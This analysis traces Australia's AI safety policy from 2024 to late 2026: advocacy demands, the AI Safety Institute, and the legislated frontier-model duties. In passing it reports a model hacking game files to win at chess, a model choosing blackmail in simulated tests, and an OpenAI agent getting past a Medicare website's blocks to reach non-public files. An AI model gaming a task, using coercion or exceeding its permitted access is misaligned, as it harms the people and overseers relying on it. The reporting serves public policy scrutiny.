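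In 2024, Good Ancestors argued that Australia should be "courageous" and use domestic rules to shape behaviour abroad. By August 2025 its proposal was more modest. Australia could require developers to meet internationally recognised standards, which would cost them little if they already met those standards elsewhere. The Lowy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank, published a warning that deferring regulation could lock Australia into frameworks written by others. The Productivity Commission is not very worried about this, because it wants Australia to borrow most of its rules from elsewhere.

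In Sadler's car comparison, Australia sets safety standards for cars even though it imports nearly all of them. A condition on selling AI in Australia could protect the Ballarat firm in the same way. It would do little about a model downloaded from a foreign website, and almost nothing about an overseas laboratory that loses control of its system. The case for a law is therefore strongest for commercial agents and weakest for the threat that the respondents considered most dangerous.

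### Trust and adoption

Good Ancestors also argues on economic grounds, without relying on catastrophic risk, that Australians use AI less than they might because they are wary of it, and that credible safety measures would give them a reason to use it more. Its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26*, from January 2025, used this argument to support an AISI. The submission reported that 69% of Australians were apprehensive about AI, the highest share anywhere, and cited an industry analysis in which fast adoption was worth 156% more a year by 2030 than slow adoption. Later in 2025, a release to the new industry ministers, Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts*, extended the argument to an AI Act. The Australian Government had itself linked the guardrails to public trust and adoption in 2024.

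The surveys leave little doubt that people want more regulation. According to the campaign's 2025 election material, in Journal of Cyber Policy's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence*, less than a third of Australians thought existing safeguards were adequate. When 933 Australians had to choose in a survey, 74% worried that the government would regulate AI too little and 26% that it would regulate too much, Noetel (2026) reported in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*. Noetel blames distrust more than regulation for slow adoption, but accepted the Productivity Commission's point that badly designed rules could slow innovation.

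It is much less certain that a law on frontier models would change how many people use AI. A University of Melbourne survey that Good Ancestors cited in August 2025 found that half of Australians used AI regularly while only 36% were willing to trust it, so many people seem to use AI without trusting it. The 156% figure compares two speeds of adoption and does not measure how much trust, let alone regulation, would affect the speed. In Noetel's survey the most common barrier was privacy, at 57%, ahead of distrust of the companies making AI, at 32%. Making developers test their models for dangerous capabilities might reassure some of the people who distrust those companies. It would not keep anyone's medical records private, and a stronger privacy law might do more for adoption than an Act aimed at frontier models.

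## What did they call for next, and what has the government done?

Good Ancestors made its three main demands before the National AI Plan came out: an institute that could evaluate advanced AI models, an Australian AI Act, and stronger protection for critical infrastructure. It is unclear whether Sadler or his colleagues put these demands to ministers or Parliament again in 2026, but government policy moved towards them. By December 2026 the AISI was testing frontier models, and the government had promised binding safety duties for the companies that build them but had not yet introduced the law.

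### The demands and where they stand

Good Ancestors' oldest request is for an institute. Its *Commonwealth Senate inquiry on adopting AI* describes the proposal it put to senators in 2024, for a body that would evaluate advanced systems, drive research on frontier safety and work with its counterparts abroad. The charity repeated the request in its January 2025 budget submission and again on 29 August 2025, in ten recommendations to the Department of Home Affairs. The AI Act was second on that list and critical infrastructure was ninth. In the same document, Good Ancestors complained that the national cybersecurity strategy had adopted a "watch and wait" posture on AI, and that Australia lacked the technical capacity to do better without an institute.

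| Demand | When Good Ancestors made it | Who it would bind, and to do what | Gap it would close | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An institute able to run its own evaluations | 2024, January 2025, August 2025 | The government, which would fund and staff it | Ministers and regulators know little about frontier models except what developers tell them | Met, though developers still give access by agreement |
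| An Australian AI Act | August 2025, after supporting the mandatory guardrails in 2024 | Mainly developers, who would assess and reduce a model's risks before release | Existing laws mostly bind deployers, and apply after the harm | Partly met: the government has announced duties but Parliament has not passed them |
| Wider coverage of AI under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act | August 2025 | Owners and operators of AI infrastructure, who would manage security risks and report cyber incidents | Essential services may come to depend on AI systems that the Act does not cover | Apparently unmet |

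The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response to the senators on 1 April 2026, about sixteen months after their inquiry's final report. It arranged the response under the National AI Plan's three goals.

### The institute starts work

Charlton said in *AI Safety Forum*, a speech to a Sydney conference in July 2026, that the AISI was testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month of operations. Kate Conroy leads the AISI, and its staff includes people who have worked at the British institute and at Google DeepMind. In May, Australia signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes to share testing methods and information about risks.

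One surprising appointment is Paul Salmon, the safety scientist who had criticised the December 2025 decision. He was to start in July as the AISI's research lead for safety science, and he may not assure ministers that current law is adequate.

Beyond testing single models, the institute is working with the Gradient Institute to study what happens when thousands of AI agents, working for different businesses, deal with one another. Charlton compared this to city traffic, where every driver can obey the rules and still end up in gridlock. Similarly, a faulty or malicious instruction might pass from agent to agent without any one organisation being at fault or able to see the whole system. Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, leads a second project on how people can check the work of AI systems more capable than they are. Charlton expected its results later in the year.

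All this satisfies what Good Ancestors asked for in 2024. Australia's AI Safety Institute also contributes to joint tests with other countries, including some on whether AI agents leak data or commit fraud. The weak point is the institute's access to models. It says on its website that it collaborates with frontier labs under memorandums of understanding, which are normally not binding. If a developer refused to hand over a model, or handed it over a week before release, the institute would have no legal recourse.

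This was David Shoebridge's "toothless tiger" complaint in December 2025, and Charlton gave the government's reply in his speech. He said the AISI "works closely with regulators without being a regulator itself" because AI will affect every part of society and each regulator already understands its own sector. Ministers would strengthen existing laws where necessary with new powers and tougher enforcement. He called the result "faster rules", not fewer.

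The reply works for the everyday harms that Charlton listed, such as an unsafe diagnostic tool or harmful surveillance of a worker. It works less well for the frontier risks that took up most of his speech. He described one model that cheated at chess by hacking the files that stored the positions of the pieces, and another that chose blackmail in 96% of trials in a simulated office. No sector regulator is responsible for checking models for such behaviour before release. His warning that by the time the evidence on frontier risks is undeniable, "the window for getting ahead of it may have closed" is another reason not to leave AI-specific rules until last.

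He then compared AI to aviation, as Sadler had a year earlier. "We do not let aircraft fly without airworthiness certification", he said, adding that Australia should not let unaligned AI into critical infrastructure either. Unlike an aviation regulator, which can ground an uncertified aircraft, the AISI can only advise.

### What did Albanese announce in July?

In June 2026 Ayres was still not convinced that an AI Act was worth writing. On 15 July the prime minister promised to legislate national standards for AI in a speech at the University of Sydney, *AI in Australia's interests* (Albanese 2026). A new Office of AI in his department would draft the standards, with a bill expected in early 2027, according to ACS's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*.

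The main duties covered data centres and creative works, and had little to do with dangerous models. In a media release also titled *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton described the standards as building on the government's existing expectations for data centres. According to *Prime Minister announces national AI regulation*, a summary by the law firm Gadens, data centres would have to underwrite new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, put at least as much electricity into it as they take out, and fund any extra water infrastructure. Companies would need the creator's consent to use Australian creative works to build or train a model.

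So the July standards would bind model developers, but mainly over the material they train on. A company could pay songwriters for their work and still release a model that helps people make pathogens. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) reports that the government would treat AI as a "critical and urgent innovation priority" for defence and national security and respond to its misuse by extremists. This would direct the work of government agencies, but it would not require developers to test anything.

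State and territory leaders later discussed the planned laws at National Cabinet and agreed that governments need to manage the energy, water and land-use impacts of large data centres.

The same month, Ayres, Leigh and Charlton announced AI safety priorities across government. Fraser (2026), in *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities*, lists a digital duty of care, a second round of privacy reform, workplace safety, consumer risks such as surveillance pricing and shopping by AI agents, and a framework for automated decisions by government. Fraser, another critic of the December decision, welcomed the renewed energy but asked whether the plan was coherent.

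Nearly all of these priorities concern how people use AI. They should help with the complaints of Digital Rights Watch and the Greens, and they show that the whole-of-government approach could produce proposals. GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced* (2026) reports that the government will legislate a digital duty of care. Of the priorities, this is the most likely to apply to frontier developers, since several of them run their own chatbots. It depends on the drafting whether the duty would also make them look for capabilities that endanger people who never use the chatbot.

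### The Medicare breach

In July, Charlton reassured his audience that failures like the blackmail were turning up in testing "before they can be discovered in the wild". But on 18 June, an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines had already got round the blocks on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme, and reached files that were not public. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) reports that OpenAI notified the government about three months later, in an email to a generic public inbox.

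The damage was slight. Albanese said the model obtained no personal details, and his deputy, Richard Marles, said the data was aggregated and had since become public, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). But the incident closely matched a scenario in Good Ancestors' August 2025 submission. The charity's example of an unauthorised agent action was an agent that is asked to do market research and breaks into confidential databases to do it.

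Parliament already had a committee to look into the breach. *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) reports that both houses set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August, before OpenAI disclosed anything. At a hearing in early October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the company's apology and said staff could now stop a training run if a model used the internet in a way it should not. He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

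Kwon's fix is good evidence for Sadler's claim about who can reduce the risk, because no Australian business could have stopped OpenAI's training run. But it doesn't show that only the developer could have helped, since a better-defended website might have kept the model out. The committee drew both lessons.

Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee, in its early advice to Albanese, recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. The committee also asked the government to immediately review the protections on all government data repositories. It wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. That condition would not apply to models trained elsewhere, such as in Texas.

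### The duties announced in November

On 10 November 2026 Albanese announced that the government would, after all, legislate safety duties for frontier AI. They would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, according to Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), and the government defines such companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models. These companies would have to:

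1. keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
2. identify and reduce serious risks from their models
3. notify the government quickly of incidents
4. allow independent evaluation of their models
5. publish a safety and security framework and keep to it
6. comply with updated standards as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce the duties with what Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) calls significant penalties, and would work with the AISI. The duties would go into the same bill as the rules on data centres and copyright. Albanese said other parts of the world had shown what happens "without guardrails or standards". The word "guardrails" had been absent from the National AI Plan's safety chapter.

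The November duties are the nearest the government has come to Good Ancestors' AI Act. In one respect they are closer to the charity's views than the 2024 guardrails were, because they avoid the single set of rules it had warned against. They don't cover a hospital that buys a scheduling tool or a small company that adapts someone else's model. This also makes them narrower than the Act the charity wanted, which would have put duties on deployers of high-risk AI as well.

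The duty to allow independent evaluation could fix the weakness in the AISI's position, because developers that refused testing would risk a penalty. But much depends on when the evaluation happens. Good Ancestors wanted developers to address the risks before release, and the government has not said whether an evaluation must be finished by then, or whether the regulator could delay a model that did badly. Nor has it said how large the penalties would be or estimated the cost of compliance. It promised more consultation before the bill but did not announce a date for it, although in July it had been aiming for early 2027.

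It is also unclear how the duties would apply to open-weight models. A foreign laboratory that publishes one may have no office or customers in Australia and could say that it does not operate there.

Alongside the six duties, the government published a rapid review of how it handles AI cyber breaches and accepted all 18 recommendations. Some of these commit it only to considering changes, which it could still decide against. Those changes include compulsory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents and amendments to criminal law, including a possible "failure to prevent" offence.

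The offence could cover break-ins by AI agents where, as Good Ancestors had pointed out, nobody has a guilty mind. Liability would depend instead on whether the company had taken proper precautions. Prosecutors would still have to show what precautions are proper for a technology that often surprises its developers, and courts might use published safety frameworks as a starting point.

OpenAI said it would work with the government on drafting the legislation. This is only weak evidence against ITIF's warning that companies might withhold their models, because OpenAI had just apologised for a break-in and was in a poor position to object.

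Anna-Maria Arabia, the chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, welcomed the standards but doubted that a regulator could be effective unless Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain. She wanted the country to "attract training compute", and named copyright licensing as the main obstacle. If she is right, the government's promises conflict. The same bill would contain the consent rule for creative works, which gives developers a reason to train elsewhere, and a government has less influence over companies that do.

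The joint committee made more than 40 recommendations when it finished its work later in November, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. It backed an AI safety regulator, noting that the prime minister had already announced one, and proposed a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor AI. It also supported training frontier models in Australia, with conditions on the companies that do so, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. The government has not yet responded.

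### Critical infrastructure and the smaller requests

The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act makes the operators of assets such as power grids, hospitals and some data centres manage security risks and report cyber attacks. Extending it to more AI infrastructure would deal with the danger of someone sabotaging the computers that AI models run on. Model testing does not deal with this danger, because a model that passes its tests is still no use to a hospital if its computers have been sabotaged.

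The government has said a lot about data centres since July, but mostly about their electricity, water and land. The first of the six duties would cover security at frontier companies, which might protect a model from theft. It would not obviously extend to a separate company that owns the data centre, or to an electricity operator that has come to rely on AI. The committee requested a review of government data repositories, but that review is about the systems an AI might attack.

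Good Ancestors has had more success with incident response, another of its August 2025 recommendations. The rapid review addressed it directly, and the six duties include compulsory notification. A company required to report within days could not leave the government uninformed for three months, as OpenAI did.

One of Good Ancestors' 2024 proposals was to change Australia's biosecurity import rules to require safety screening of synthetic DNA, which would not need AI companies' cooperation. Someone who gets a pathogen's design from a chatbot still has to obtain the genetic material, and a supplier who checks orders may catch them whichever model they used, including a downloaded one with its safeguards removed. The proposal is not among the July priorities Fraser listed.
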